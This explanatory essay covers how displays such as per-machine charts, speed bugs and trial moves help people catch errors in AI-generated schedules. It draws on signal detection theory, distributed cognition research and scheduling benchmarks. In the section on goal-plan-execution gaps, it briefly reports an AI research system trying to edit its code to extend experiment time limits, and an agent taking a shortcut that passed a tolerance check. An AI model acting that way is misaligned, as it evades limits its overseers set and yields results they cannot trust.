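# How External Representations Help People Find Errors in AI-Generated Plans

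## Plans, constraints and what counts as catching an error

An external representation is information outside the head, such as a list, a chart, a map or an arrangement of objects, that a person uses while thinking. People use them to check plans because a large plan has more parts than anyone can keep in mind at once. AI systems now propose many of these plans, and a human reviewer has to accept, change or reject each one, often without having done any of the work behind it. What the reviewer notices depends partly on how the plan is displayed. Research on this comes from cognitive science, air traffic control, spaceflight scheduling and, more recently, experiments with AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps.

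A plan is a set of actions, ordered or partly ordered, that should reach a goal. A schedule is a plan whose actions have times, people and equipment. *Bridging the Gap Between Planning and Scheduling*, by Smith, Frank and Jónsson, describes AI planning research as often dealing with problems where one choice of action leads to further choices and the actions interfere with one another. It describes scheduling research as dealing with much larger problems where the actions are mostly settled and the difficulty is ordering them. Errors in plans therefore tend to be wrong actions, while schedules tend to fail by giving the right actions impossible times.

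A constraint is a condition that an acceptable plan must meet, and a violation is a place where a plan fails to meet one. In *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) trace most scheduling constraints to a few recurring relations: one activity must finish before another starts, a machine takes one job at a time, several jobs share a limited pool of workers, or an activity can run in more than one way, each with its own duration and needs. A constraint is encoded if the software holds it in a form it can test, and unencoded if only people know it.

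### A laboratory morning

Suppose an AI system has drawn up the following schedule for Ana and Ben, who must prepare two batches of samples and run them through a centrifuge and a scanner.

| Time | Person | Job | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–10:00 | Ana | Prepares batches 1 and 2 | none |
| 9:30–10:30 | Ben | Calibrates the scanner | Scanner |
| 10:00–11:00 | Ana | Spins batch 1 | Centrifuge |
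| 10:30–11:30 | Ben | Spins batch 2 | Centrifuge |
| 11:00–12:00 | Ana | Scans batch 1 | Scanner |
| 12:00–13:00 | Ben | Scans batch 2 | Scanner |

The software has three rules. Each person or machine does one job at a time. Each batch goes through preparation, then the centrifuge, then the scanner. Someone must calibrate the scanner before anyone uses it.

The schedule breaks the first rule between 10:30 and 11:00, when both batches need the centrifuge. The error is easy to miss because neither Ana nor Ben ever has two jobs at once, each batch goes through its steps in order, and the scanner is ready half an hour before its first use. A reader will notice the overlap only by tracking the centrifuge's use through the morning.

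A second fault is that the last scan runs until 13:00 but the scanner room closes at 12:30. The software can't detect this because only the reviewer knows the closing time. Fixing the first fault doesn't help. If Ben waits until 11:00 for the centrifuge, his spin ends at 12:00 and his scan still runs until 13:00, though the schedule now satisfies every rule in the software. If both batches leave preparation at 10:00, no schedule can end before 13:00, because the two one-hour spins must share a single centrifuge and the last scan takes another hour. Someone has to come in at 8:30 or arrange for the room to stay open later.

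### Five kinds of error

The closing time and the centrifuge overlap are different kinds of error, and there are at least three more:

- A broken encoded constraint: the plan violates a rule that the software holds, as with the centrifuge.
- A missing requirement: the plan fails a need that nobody gave to the software, as with the scanner room.
- A hidden assumption: the plan depends on something that nobody has stated. The laboratory schedule works only if Ben knows how to run the scanner and if an hour in the centrifuge includes the time to load it.
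- A false input: the reasoning is sound and a fact behind it is wrong. The equipment register might show a working centrifuge when the real one is away for repair.
- A legal but poor choice: the plan meets every constraint and serves the goal badly. On a day when the scanner room stayed open late, leaving the second scan until 17:00 would break no rule.

Automatic checkers can test the first kind thoroughly, but only against the rules they have. A solver, the program that searches for a schedule satisfying a set of formal constraints, works only on the version of the problem it receives. Sharma and Sharma point out that a single omitted or misread relation changes which schedules count as feasible, without any warning. They also found that smaller language models, asked to write code for a solver, often produced programs that ran and passed the solver but didn't match the problem in the prompt.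 A result of "no violations found" therefore applies only to the encoded constraints.

A person has to identify missing requirements and hidden assumptions at least once. After the reviewer enters 12:30 as the closing time, the software can test that constraint in every later schedule. To help find false inputs, a program can compare two records and report that they disagree, but if the register is the only record, somebody has to go and look at the centrifuge. Software can also rank legal schedules if someone gives it a criterion. The usual criterion is makespan, the time from the first start to the last finish, and the repaired laboratory schedule is optimal by that measure. The reviewer has to decide whether makespan is the right criterion on a given morning.

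### From goal to plan to execution

An agent goes through several steps before the reviewer sees a result, and errors can enter at each. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, Passi and Singh describe these steps. The user gives a goal, and a language model interprets it and breaks it into a plan. The agent then carries out the plan on files, data and outside services, and produces an output and a record of its actions. Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between the request and what the agent does.

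Requirements go missing at the start, when someone writes the prompt. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory whose members were testing coding agents, and watched them argue over how much of a scientific method to include in the prompt. A sparse prompt left the agent to supply the method, but a full one required the scientist to spell out every important detail, which defeats much of the point of delegating and risked giving the agent the solution. The reviewer of Ana and Ben's schedule has a similar problem, because nobody lists every closing time in the building before asking for a timetable.

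A model can introduce hidden assumptions when it turns a goal into steps. One agent in the laboratory had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's practice is to average each fly's speed and then average across flies. The agent instead used one fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the final numbers fell within the benchmark's tolerance. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong." The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the steps.

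During execution, data can become wrong without any obvious sign. Another task was to label each moment of a walking fly's movement as leg planted or leg moving. The researcher pointed out that the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them without adjusting will shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the plot still looks plausible. Even an encoded constraint can fail at this stage. Passi and Singh report that the company Sakana AI, while testing a research system called the AI Scientist, set time limits on experiments and found the system trying to edit the code to extend them.

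These cases come from one laboratory and one company's tests. They are good evidence of how errors arise, but they don't show how often this happens.

### How often AI-generated schedules are infeasible

*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, August 2026) measures how often schedules written by language models break encoded constraints. The benchmark gave thirteen models 1,132 scheduling problems in ordinary English, drawn from standard research collections on factory jobs, projects, university timetables and nurse rosters. A program checked each answer against all the hard constraints of the original problem and counted a schedule as feasible only if it broke none. The table gives the results for six of the models. In a job-shop problem, each job passes through a fixed sequence of machines, and in a project problem, activities draw on shared resources.

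| Model | Feasible, all problems | Job-shop problems (262) | Single-mode project problems (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.9% | 98.1% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 29.5% | 9.5% | 12.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 25.0% | 45.8% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.9% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all thirteen | 15.2% | 14.5% | 3.5% |

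The best model failed to produce a feasible schedule for 44% of the problems, and the average model failed for about 85%. The laboratory morning is roughly a small job-shop problem, and GPT-5.5 almost never failed on problems of that type, though it produced a feasible timetable for only one of the 21 university problems.

The models in this test had to return only the finished schedule, so they could not write out their reasoning, run code or call a solver. When Sharma and Sharma let GPT-5.4 write solver code instead, the share it solved of a subset of 470 problems rose from 8.5% to 39.6%. The newest model tested, GPT-5.5, dates from April 2026. A reviewer who works today with a newer model and a solver should expect fewer broken rules than the table shows. How many fewer probably depends on how the request is written. GPT-5.5 solved 84.0% of the same 470 problems when they were worded plainly,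 but 61.5% after the researchers changed the names, the phrasing and the order of the constraints without changing the underlying problems.

The benchmark's prompts stated every requirement, so these rates don't cover errors caused by missing requirements, such as a closing time that only a reviewer knows. The results do provide some evidence of schedules that satisfy the constraints but are poor choices. With the plain wording, half of GPT-5.5's feasible schedules were within 4.3% of the best known solution, but the average shortfall was 747.1% because a few feasible schedules were extremely bad.

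### Measuring the reviewer

Judging whether a plan is flawed is a detection task. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the standard way to score such tasks, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who supervise AI. The method starts with the hit rate, H, which is the share of flawed plans that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate, F, which is the share of sound plans that the reviewer rejects.

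Both depend on two separate things. Each plan leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion, higher on average for flawed plans than for sound ones, though the two ranges overlap. The reviewer rejects a plan when the suspicion passes some cutoff. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, or how well the reviewer can tell flawed plans from sound ones. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cutoff from the neutral point midway between them. A positive c means that the reviewer leans towards accepting, a negative c towards rejecting. The formulas are

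d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve.

A reviewer who sees 100 plans, 20 of them flawed, might catch 14 of the flawed plans and reject 8 of the 80 sound ones. The hit rate H is then 14/20, or 0.70, and the false-alarm rate F is 8/80, or 0.10. Their z values are 0.52 and −1.28, so d′ is about 1.8 and c is about 0.38. This reviewer distinguishes flawed plans from sound ones fairly well and tends to accept a plan when unsure.

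Percent correct would not show most of that. The reviewer judged 86 plans correctly, but someone who accepted all 100 without reading them would score 80. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar example, in which two imaginary people take a face-recognition test. One scores 84% and the other 74%, although both have a d′ of 2.0. Their scores differ only because the second person is more willing to say "yes". The encyclopedia also warns against testing with only one kind of item. A reviewer who sees only flawed plans can get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

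Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) call for different remedies. Quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that this usually happens because their criterion changes, so remedies for failing sensitivity would not work. A display that makes the centrifuge overlap easier to see should raise d′, while a banner telling the reviewer to be careful may only move c. With a neutral criterion and the same ability to tell flawed plans from sound ones (d′ = 1.8), the reviewer above would catch about 16 flawed plans instead of 14, but would also reject about 15 sound ones instead of 8.

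Where the cutoff ought to be depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same theory to checking AI-assisted work, gives the threshold that maximises expected value:

β* = (share of sound plans ÷ share of flawed plans) × (value of accepting a sound plan + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of catching a flawed plan + cost of a miss)

The reviewer rejects a plan when their level of suspicion is at least β times as likely to arise with a flawed plan as with a sound one. For the reviewer in the example, β is about 2. With four sound plans to every flawed one, that is the best setting, β*, if judging a flawed plan correctly matters about twice as much as judging a sound one correctly. If it matters ten times as much, β* falls to 0.4, and a reviewer of the same sensitivity should catch about 18 of the 20 flawed plans and wrongly reject about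 28 of the 80 sound ones. The formula also favours acceptance when few plans are flawed, which is one of several reasons reviewers miss rare errors.

The measures assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for flawed and sound plans, and Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal spread as particularly doubtful. Testing these assumptions requires graded ratings, not just accept-or-reject decisions. A hit or false-alarm rate of 0 or 1 is also a problem, because z is infinite at those values. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of flawed and sound plans.

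Another difficulty is that a hit does not show which faults the reviewer noticed. Someone who rejects the laboratory schedule because of the centrifuge scores a hit even if they never considered the scanner room. When the schedule comes back with the centrifuge corrected, they approve it, still without having considered the scanner room. It is therefore useful for studies to record which fault the reviewer named. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Accuracy*, in an experiment where language models audited restaurant recommendations. Of the correct rejections, 98% named the requirement that the recommendation actually broke.

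### Time, confidence and preference

Many studies of displays also report how long people took, how sure they felt or which version they liked, all of which can change without a change in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with different kinds of AI help or none. People who got a plain recommendation took 28.9 seconds on average, while those who got tools for exploring the evidence, and no recommendation, took 48.5. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. However, people with a recommendation used a looser criterion than those with no help, meaning that they needed less evidence before they said a theme was present. Judging sets of words is very different from checking laboratory schedules, but the result suggests that the time people take is not good evidence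 of how skilled or careful they are.

Confidence can track accuracy. In signal detection theory, strong evidence makes a person both surer and more often right, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. But confidence can stop tracking accuracy when something other than evidence raises it. Chen and colleagues cite research in which AI explanations made people more confident, and more willing to accept wrong output, without improving their decisions.

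Preference is even further removed from catching errors. A reviewer may like a display because it is familiar or because it makes the job feel finished. Ana and Ben could both enjoy using a timeline and still fail to notice that the plan has them both using the centrifuge at half past ten.

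## External representations and the work they take over from the reader

A list of the laboratory jobs and a timeline both contain everything a reader needs to find the centrifuge overlap, but they leave the reader with different amounts of work. Research on distributed cognition tries to describe that work exactly. Distributed cognition is the view that people can carry out a cognitive task jointly with the objects and displays they use, with some steps happening in someone's head and others on paper or on a dial.

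### How pilots keep track of landing speeds

*Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) treats the navigation team on the bridge of a US Navy ship as a single computing system. On this account, navigation consists of passing information between media, some inside people's heads and some outside. A person using a navigation tool has very different cognitive abilities from the same person without it. Adding people does not always help, and more communication was not always better in Hutchins's computer simulations of groups.

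An airliner's cockpit gives a smaller example. Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, describes how the crew of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 prepares to land. A wing designed for fast flight loses its lift at low speed, so the pilots extend slats and flaps, which enlarge the wing, as the plane slows. Each wing setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight. The crew keeps track of these speeds as follows:

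1. About half an hour before landing, one pilot reads the plane's weight from a display and opens a booklet at the card for that weight. The card for 122,000 pounds gives 227 knots with everything retracted, 177 with the slats out, and so on down to 128 for landing.
2. The pilot puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud.
3. Each pilot slides small markers, called speed bugs, to the main speeds on the rim of their own airspeed dial.
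4. When the needle nears a bug, the pilot who is flying calls for the next flap setting.

Speed bugs, the markers set on an airspeed dial, let a pilot simply see how close the needle is to a marker instead of remembering each speed, reading the scale and comparing two numbers. Hutchins objects to calling the bugs a memory aid, because they don't improve the pilots' memories. The pilots are doing a different and easier task, and the whole system of pilots, speed card and dials does the remembering.

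Another marker, the orange "salmon bug", shows the target speed for the final approach. One pilot must report any deviation of more than five knots. The base of the bug is about ten knots wide, so instead of subtracting one speed from another, the pilot can check whether the needle still points at it. The engineers chose the width to make the bug easy to find without hiding more than one large mark on the scale, and had not planned this use.

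The arrangement also gives the crew chances to catch mistakes. The card shows the weight as well as the speeds, and it normally sits a few inches below the weight display, so either pilot can see whether the two weights agree. Before landing, each pilot compares their own bugs with the card and with the other pilot's bugs. Comparing the card with the weight display would expose a wrong card, but comparing the two pilots' bugs would not, since both pilots took their speeds from that card. Hutchins observed more than 100 flights, but the paper does not count the errors that crews made or caught.

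The airspeed needle in a cockpit moves with the speed of the plane, but a bar on a laboratory schedule stays where it is if the centrifuge breaks. *The Roles of Humans and Computers in Distributed Planning for Dynamic Domains* (Shalin, 2005), which draws on planning for the US Space Shuttle, describes planning displays as only loosely connected to the physical world. People therefore have to interpret them, and a bar based on a false input looks the same as any other.

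### Same information, different effort

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two displays informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in each from the other. The displays are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy with one is quick and easy with the other. A table of coordinates and a graph of the same points can be informationally equivalent, but a peak is far easier to see in the graph.

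To find out where the difference comes from, Larkin and Simon divided problem solving into search (finding the relevant facts), recognition (seeing that a rule applies to them) and inference (drawing the conclusion). They then worked through a physics problem in which the solver has to find the ratio of two weights that balance on a system of ropes and three pulleys. In one version, the facts formed a list of 25 items. In the other, each fact had a location, as in a diagram, and a solver who attended to a location could use every fact there.

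Both versions required the same seven inferences. The solver had to examine items 138 times with the list but did almost no searching with the diagram, because the facts for each step were at the current location or next to it.

With the list, the first and last steps took the most examinations, 25 and 31 of the 138. In both steps, the reader has to establish that a weight hangs from certain ropes and no others, which requires going through the whole list. Much of plan checking also requires ruling things out. To approve Ben's use of the centrifuge, the reviewer has to know that nobody else is using it at the time.

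In a second problem, a geometry proof, recognition was the main difficulty. The problem's wording left out most of the points, line segments and angles that the theorems refer to, so a solver working from sentences had to derive some 40 facts about them before using any theorem. Someone looking at a drawing sees these facts immediately. The geometric inferences were the same in both versions.

These figures come from a formal model, not from measurements of people, and Larkin and Simon assume that seeing such features takes almost no effort. They also warn that a diagram helps only if it groups the facts that the reader will use together, and only if the reader knows how to use it. Anyone can see the empty squares on a chessboard, but a strong player also sees an open file, a clear path towards the opponent's side. Physics students who won't draw diagrams may not know how to make inferences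 from them.

### Rules in the head and rules in the objects

Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, tested these ideas on people. They use "representational effect" for the finding that different forms of the same formal structure can lead people to behave very differently. For example, multiplying 73 by 27 is much easier than multiplying LXXIII by XXVII.

One explanation of the effect divides the rules of a task into internal and external ones. An internal rule is given in the instructions, and people have to remember it. An external rule is built into the objects, so people follow it without being told.

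Their experiments used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves objects of different sizes between three places. Most versions keep the largest object at the bottom, but Zhang and Norman reversed the order. The rules were:

1. Move only one object at a time.
2. Move an object only to a place where it will be the largest.
3. Move only the largest object at a place.

In the main experiment, 18 students each solved three versions, all presented as a story about a waitress in an eccentric restaurant.

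| Version | Rules to remember | Rules built into the objects |
|---|---|---|
| Oranges on plates | 1, 2 and 3 | None |
| Doughnuts (plastic rings) on poles | 1 and 2 | 3: a ring can't leave a pole while another is on top of it |
| Full cups of coffee on plates | 1 | 2 and 3: a small cup placed on a larger one would spill the coffee, and a cup can't move while another stands on it |

The three versions have the same positions and legal moves. Before starting each one, the students had to recite its stated rules twice without a mistake.

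The puzzle was easier when the objects contained more of the rules. Students took the most time and moves and made the most errors with the oranges, and did best on all three measures with the coffee cups. All three differences between oranges and coffee were statistically significant (p < 0.01 for time). The oranges also led to more errors than the doughnuts (p < 0.03), though the differences in time and moves were weaker (p < 0.1). The doughnuts and coffee did not differ significantly on any measure, but with only 18 students, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from the second external rule. Students broke only internal rules, never external ones.

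Two more experiments, with 24 students each, varied the number of rules from one to four. When the objects enforced every rule except the first, nobody made an error. When the students had to remember all the rules, the version with three rules was the hardest. It took up to ten times as long to solve as the version with one rule, after adjusting for the minimum number of moves. Because the two versions have different rules, that ratio does not measure the effect of presenting the same puzzle in different forms.

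In a final experiment, 36 students solved versions in which all the rules were internal, but size, colour or location showed each object's rank and state. Students were faster and made fewer errors when location showed this than when size or colour did. Zhang and Norman suggest that people need location anyway to connect an object's size with its colour, so using it directly saves a step.

### From solving a puzzle to checking a plan

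Zhang and Norman offer two explanations for why the coffee version was easier, and only the second applies to reviewers. The first is that the cups suggested a good strategy, getting the smallest object into its final place before the others. Students did this in 16 of the 18 coffee games, but in only 11 of the orange games and 10 of the doughnut games. Such a strategy helps someone looking for a solution, but a reviewer already has a proposed solution and needs the strategy only to repair it. The results for total time and number of moves are therefore weak evidence about review.

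The second explanation is that solvers have to check each move against the rules. They can check an external rule by looking, but they have to remember an internal rule and apply it mentally, which uses working memory. A reviewer makes the same kind of comparison, so this result could carry over to reviewing. The error counts are the best evidence for it, because each error was an illegal move that the student didn't catch. The advantage of location over colour and size could carry over for the same reason.

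However, the students never had to tell a flawed solution from a sound one, so the experiments did not measure hit rates or false-alarm rates. They made no errors on external rules largely because the poles and cups made illegal moves impossible or obviously unwise, whereas a planner can still draw two overlapping bars on a chart. The finding therefore supports software that blocks an illegal booking, for instance by greying out the option, more strongly than it supports a chart on which the reader has to notice one.

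When an external representation enforces a rule, people may follow the rule without learning it. Few students could state the rules that the coffee cups had enforced when the researchers asked them afterwards. People who haven't learned a rule may not notice when a plan made with some other tool breaks it.

Noughts and crosses is somewhat closer to checking, because a player has to notice the opponent's threats and block them. In *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes in a Distributed Problem Solving*, Zhang (1993) gave each of 80 students one of four versions of the game. Depending on the version, a player won by completing a line, picking three numbers that add up to 15, or collecting three circles that contained the same shape or the same colour. The students played against a computer that never lost, and they had to reach ten draws in a row within 50 games.

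The most students succeeded with lines, followed by colours. Shapes were no better than numbers, even though the shapes were on the screen and the sums were not. Zhang had expected shapes to be harder than colours because people have to examine shapes one at a time but can look for a colour everywhere at once. Displaying information may therefore help little if the reader still has to search for it. However, a wrong first or second move always lost the game, and Zhang attributes the results mainly to the opening moves that each version suggested. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about noticing threats.

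### The laboratory schedule in three forms

Ana and Ben's schedule has six jobs. Here they are in no particular order:

- Ben scans batch 2 on the scanner, 12:00–13:00
- Ana spins batch 1 in the centrifuge, 10:00–11:00
- Ben calibrates the scanner, 9:30–10:30
- Ana scans batch 1 on the scanner, 11:00–12:00
- Ana prepares both batches, 9:00–10:00
- Ben spins batch 2 in the centrifuge, 10:30–11:30

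To be sure that no two jobs clash, a reader has to check every pair of jobs, and six jobs make 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 pairs. A pair clashes if the two jobs overlap in time and need the same person or machine. Four of the pairs overlap in time and nine share a person or machine, but only the pair of centrifuge jobs does both. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of jobs, reaching 1,770 for a schedule of 60.

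The second form is a chart with one row per person. Each column is the half hour that starts at the time shown.

| | 9:00 | 9:30 | 10:00 | 10:30 | 11:00 | 11:30 | 12:00 | 12:30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Prepare | Prepare | Spin 1 | Spin 1 | Scan 1 | Scan 1 | | |
| Ben | | Calibrate | Calibrate | Spin 2 | Spin 2 | | Scan 2 | Scan 2 |

A reader can see at once that neither person has two jobs at the same time. The centrifuge overlap is still hard to spot because the clashing jobs are in different rows. Ana and Ben are both busy in four of the half hours, but only the one at 10:30 is a conflict. Its column looks like the columns on either side, so to find the conflict the reader has to remember that both spins need the same machine.

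The third form has one row per machine.

| | 9:00 | 9:30 | 10:00 | 10:30 | 11:00 | 11:30 | 12:00 | 12:30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | | | Spin 1 (Ana) | Spin 1 (Ana), Spin 2 (Ben) | Spin 2 (Ben) | | | |
| Scanner | | Calibrate (Ben) | Calibrate (Ben) | | Scan 1 (Ana) | Scan 1 (Ana) | Scan 2 (Ben) | Scan 2 (Ben) |
| No machine | Prepare (Ana) | Prepare (Ana) | | | | | | |

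Now the two spins fall in the same cell, and on a drawn timeline they would appear as two overlapping bars. The reader only has to compare each job with the next one in its row, because if any two jobs in the same row overlap, at least one job in that row overlaps the next. That takes one comparison for the centrifuge and two for the scanner. With 60 jobs spread over ten machines, it would take 50 comparisons instead of 1,770, and the reader could make each one by eye.

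For a reader who knows that spinning means using the centrifuge, the three forms are informationally equivalent in Larkin and Simon's sense. They are not computationally equivalent, and none is best for every task. Suppose the schedule had Ben instead of Ana scan batch 1 at 11:00. He would be double-booked, because he would still be at the centrifuge until 11:30. A reader would easily see this in the chart with a row per person but could easily miss it in the chart with a row per machine. A chart with a row per batch would be better for checking that each batch goes through its steps in the right order.

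In general, a display helps readers with the constraints that its layout makes visible and leaves them to work out the others. Software can encode a constraint that its chart doesn't show. For example, it can store the rule about the centrifuge and still draw the chart that hides the overlap. The findings on pulleys and puzzles fit this general principle, though experiments on real graphs and timelines are a better test of it.

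Colour could make up for some of what a layout leaves out. If the chart with a row per person showed all centrifuge jobs in the same colour, the reader could look for two cells of that colour in the same column. Zhang and Norman's last experiment gives some reason to think this would work less well than giving the centrifuge its own row.

The closing time of the scanner room is a harder test. The room closes at 12:30, but the list gives 13:00 as the end of the last scan, and both charts show that scan filling the 12:30 column. A reviewer who has the closing time in mind can find the error with a single comparison in any of the three forms, but none of them helps a reviewer who hasn't thought of it. The rule predicts this, since none of the layouts represents the room's opening hours.

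A vertical line at 12:30 would work like a speed bug, because the reader would see the last scan cross it. But pilots set speed bugs from a printed card, and the laboratory has no card that gives the closing time.

### More than a memory aid

Kirsh (2010), in *Thinking with external representations*, argues that saving memory is only one reason people write, draw and build things to help them think. Another is that external things persist. Someone assembling twenty jigsaw pieces mentally may lose the arrangement when they try to add another, but pieces on a table stay where they are. Likewise, a reviewer can leave a chart to look something up and return to find the chart unchanged.

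Because a drawing persists, people can also reinterpret it. Kirsh cites research on ambiguous figures in which people who had formed a mental image before noticing the ambiguity were unlikely to find the second interpretation, though people usually find it when the drawing is in front of them. This may matter to a reviewer who has accepted an AI system's account of a plan and needs to take a fresh look at it.

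Several people can share an external representation. If Ana and Ben look at the chart together, either can point to a job and ask about it, and Ben may mention that he has never run the scanner. People can also rearrange a representation to learn something, which is a kind of epistemic action. Sorting the list by machine, for example, would put the two centrifuge jobs on adjacent lines.

Architects use scale models similarly. According to Kirsh, they look at a model from unusual angles, measure and compare its parts, and search for violated constraints. A physical model also proves that its parts can exist together, because nobody can build an inconsistent one. A chart doesn't prove this, since it can show two jobs using one centrifuge at the same time. A planner who had to lay out the schedule with a single wooden block for the centrifuge could not make those jobs overlap.

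Kirsh also raises the objection that a reader still has to find an item on a display, see it as a unit and understand it, which may take more effort in a cluttered display than remembering the item. He says that nobody really knows how the two compare. It also takes effort to connect a display with what it describes, as when people turn a map to match the streets around them.

Even with a good display, readers have to work out in their heads whatever it doesn't show. The chart with a row per machine shows only that two jobs overlap. The reader has to know that the laboratory has one centrifuge and that it can't spin both batches at once. If it could, the overlap would be fine, and a reviewer who rejected the schedule because of it would be raising a false alarm.

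## Epistemic actions as a way of checking

The three charts of Ana and Ben's morning are static. If the reviewer can also move the jobs, they can do by hand some of the work that the charts leave them to do mentally. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) call an action pragmatic if its main function is to bring someone closer to a physical goal. They call it epistemic if its main function is to make thinking easier, by reducing how much a person has to remember, how many mental steps they take or how likely they are to make a mistake.

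Someone who roughly sorts nuts and bolts before assembling a machine is acting epistemically, because the sorting makes parts quicker to find later but doesn't assemble any of the machine. A novice chess player who pushes a piece forward to see how the opponent might reply is also acting epistemically. If the player then puts the piece back, they have learned something without changing the board.

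### Extra moves in Tetris

Kirsh and Maglio studied people playing Tetris, a video game in which shapes made of four squares fall one at a time down a screen. The player can turn a shape, slide it left or right, or drop it immediately, and scores by filling rows. Players have little time to spare. Each turn or slide moves the shape closer to its final position or further from it, so wasted moves are easy to count.

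If players decided where a shape should go before touching it, they would turn it only as far as necessary. A shape with four distinct orientations would need 0, 1, 2 or 3 turns, an average of 1.5 if all four final orientations are equally likely. Players turned the shapes more than this. They also started turning early, commonly 400 to 600 milliseconds after a shape appeared and occasionally within 100 milliseconds, before the whole shape was on the screen.

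Kirsh and Maglio interpret the earliest turns as a way to uncover information. A turn can bring the hidden part of a shape into view 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner than waiting would. Players were most likely to turn shapes early when the visible part could belong to more than one shape and its column gave no further clue.

People can also turn a shape by hand instead of imagining it turned. Players could turn a shape by 90 degrees in as little as 100 milliseconds. Kirsh and Maglio estimated that imagining the same turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds, based on a pilot test in which three players judged whether two shapes were the same or mirror images. That estimate looks too high. Response times in the pilot ran from roughly 600 to 1,300 milliseconds, including those for pairs that needed no rotation, so players must have spent a good part of each recognising the shapes and pressing a button.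 Physical rotation is probably still faster, but by less than the estimate implies.

The behaviour most like checking a plan came before only about 1% of drops. The player slid the shape to the wall and back, apparently counting squares to confirm that it was above the right column. Players can't undo a drop, and columns are harder to judge from higher up. Expert players normally dropped a shape from an average of 15.7 squares above its resting place, but from 20.1 squares after making this check. Sliding a shape away from its target can't be a step towards the target, so this is the clearest epistemic action in the data.

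### Whether the habit grows with skill

In *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* (1996), Maglio and Kirsh followed two beginners through about 20 hours of Tetris each. Both became faster. One of them, whose results the paper gives in detail, also made more extra turns, beyond the shortest route, with 4% of shapes as a beginner, 5% at an intermediate stage and 7% as an expert. Clumsiness is an unlikely explanation, because the extra turns were much more common with some shapes than with others. They also tended to happen when a shape had reached its final orientation unusually early, probably before the player had decided where to put it.

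Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, came to the opposite conclusion. ("Complementary action" is a later name for epistemic action.) They collected 173 games from 59 players whose qualifying scores ranged from 867 to 236,305 points. Most of the games came from tournaments they ran at a fan convention. They counted possible epistemic actions by five criteria, such as sliding a shape to a wall and then no more than three squares back. The best players took very few such actions by any criterion. One of them scored over a million points in a game of 1,281 shapes, and turned a shape too far only once and back and forth only five times.

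Under the looser criteria, these actions were more common among intermediate players than among the weakest, but less common again among the best. Destefano and colleagues divided players into five skill groups, and they estimate that 20 hours of practice would have taken the 1996 players only to the second-lowest. The two studies may therefore describe different parts of the same rise and fall.

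The studies are also hard to compare for other reasons. Maglio and Kirsh used only the slow parts of each game, while Destefano and colleagues pooled all of each player's shapes. Better players reach faster levels, where they have less time for extra moves, which could explain some of the decline. In the tournament version, each shape appeared whole, so players didn't need to rotate it early to reveal it. Researchers also can't use any of the criteria to distinguish a check from a change of mind. A player who slides a shape right and then left may be counting squares or may have just noticed a better gap.

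It is also uncertain how much time these moves save. Maglio, Wenger and Copeland (2003), in *The Benefits of Epistemic Action Outweigh the Costs*, asked 15 students to judge whether a shape would fit a gap, sometimes after a brief preview of the shape, the gap or both. The students took 528 milliseconds on average with a preview and 673 without, a saving of 145 milliseconds. Two keystrokes would take about 500 milliseconds at the average pace in Kirsh and Maglio's data. The title's claim depends on comparing the percentage increase in mental processing rate with the time for two keystrokes as a percentage of a trial lasting more than four seconds.

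A Tetris champion has placed the same seven shapes many thousands of times and can see a fit that other people need to test. Someone reviewing an AI-generated schedule often lacks that practice because they are seeing the schedule for the first time. A person who approves a similar roster every week may stop making trial moves because they no longer need them, so few trial moves would be poor evidence of careless checking in their case.

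Loader (2012) raises a more basic objection in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, arguing that the two categories overlap so much that pragmatic actions may not be a type of action at all. Loader also argues that "epistemic action" stops being a useful term if it covers too much. Kirsh and Maglio accept that one action can serve both purposes, as when a turn brings a shape towards its final orientation and also makes it easier to recognise. Similarly, a reviewer who moves Ben's spin to 11:00 may be testing the plan, repairing it or both. For a display designer, whether the reviewer can make the move without committing to it matters more than the intention behind it.

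### Moves that do not count

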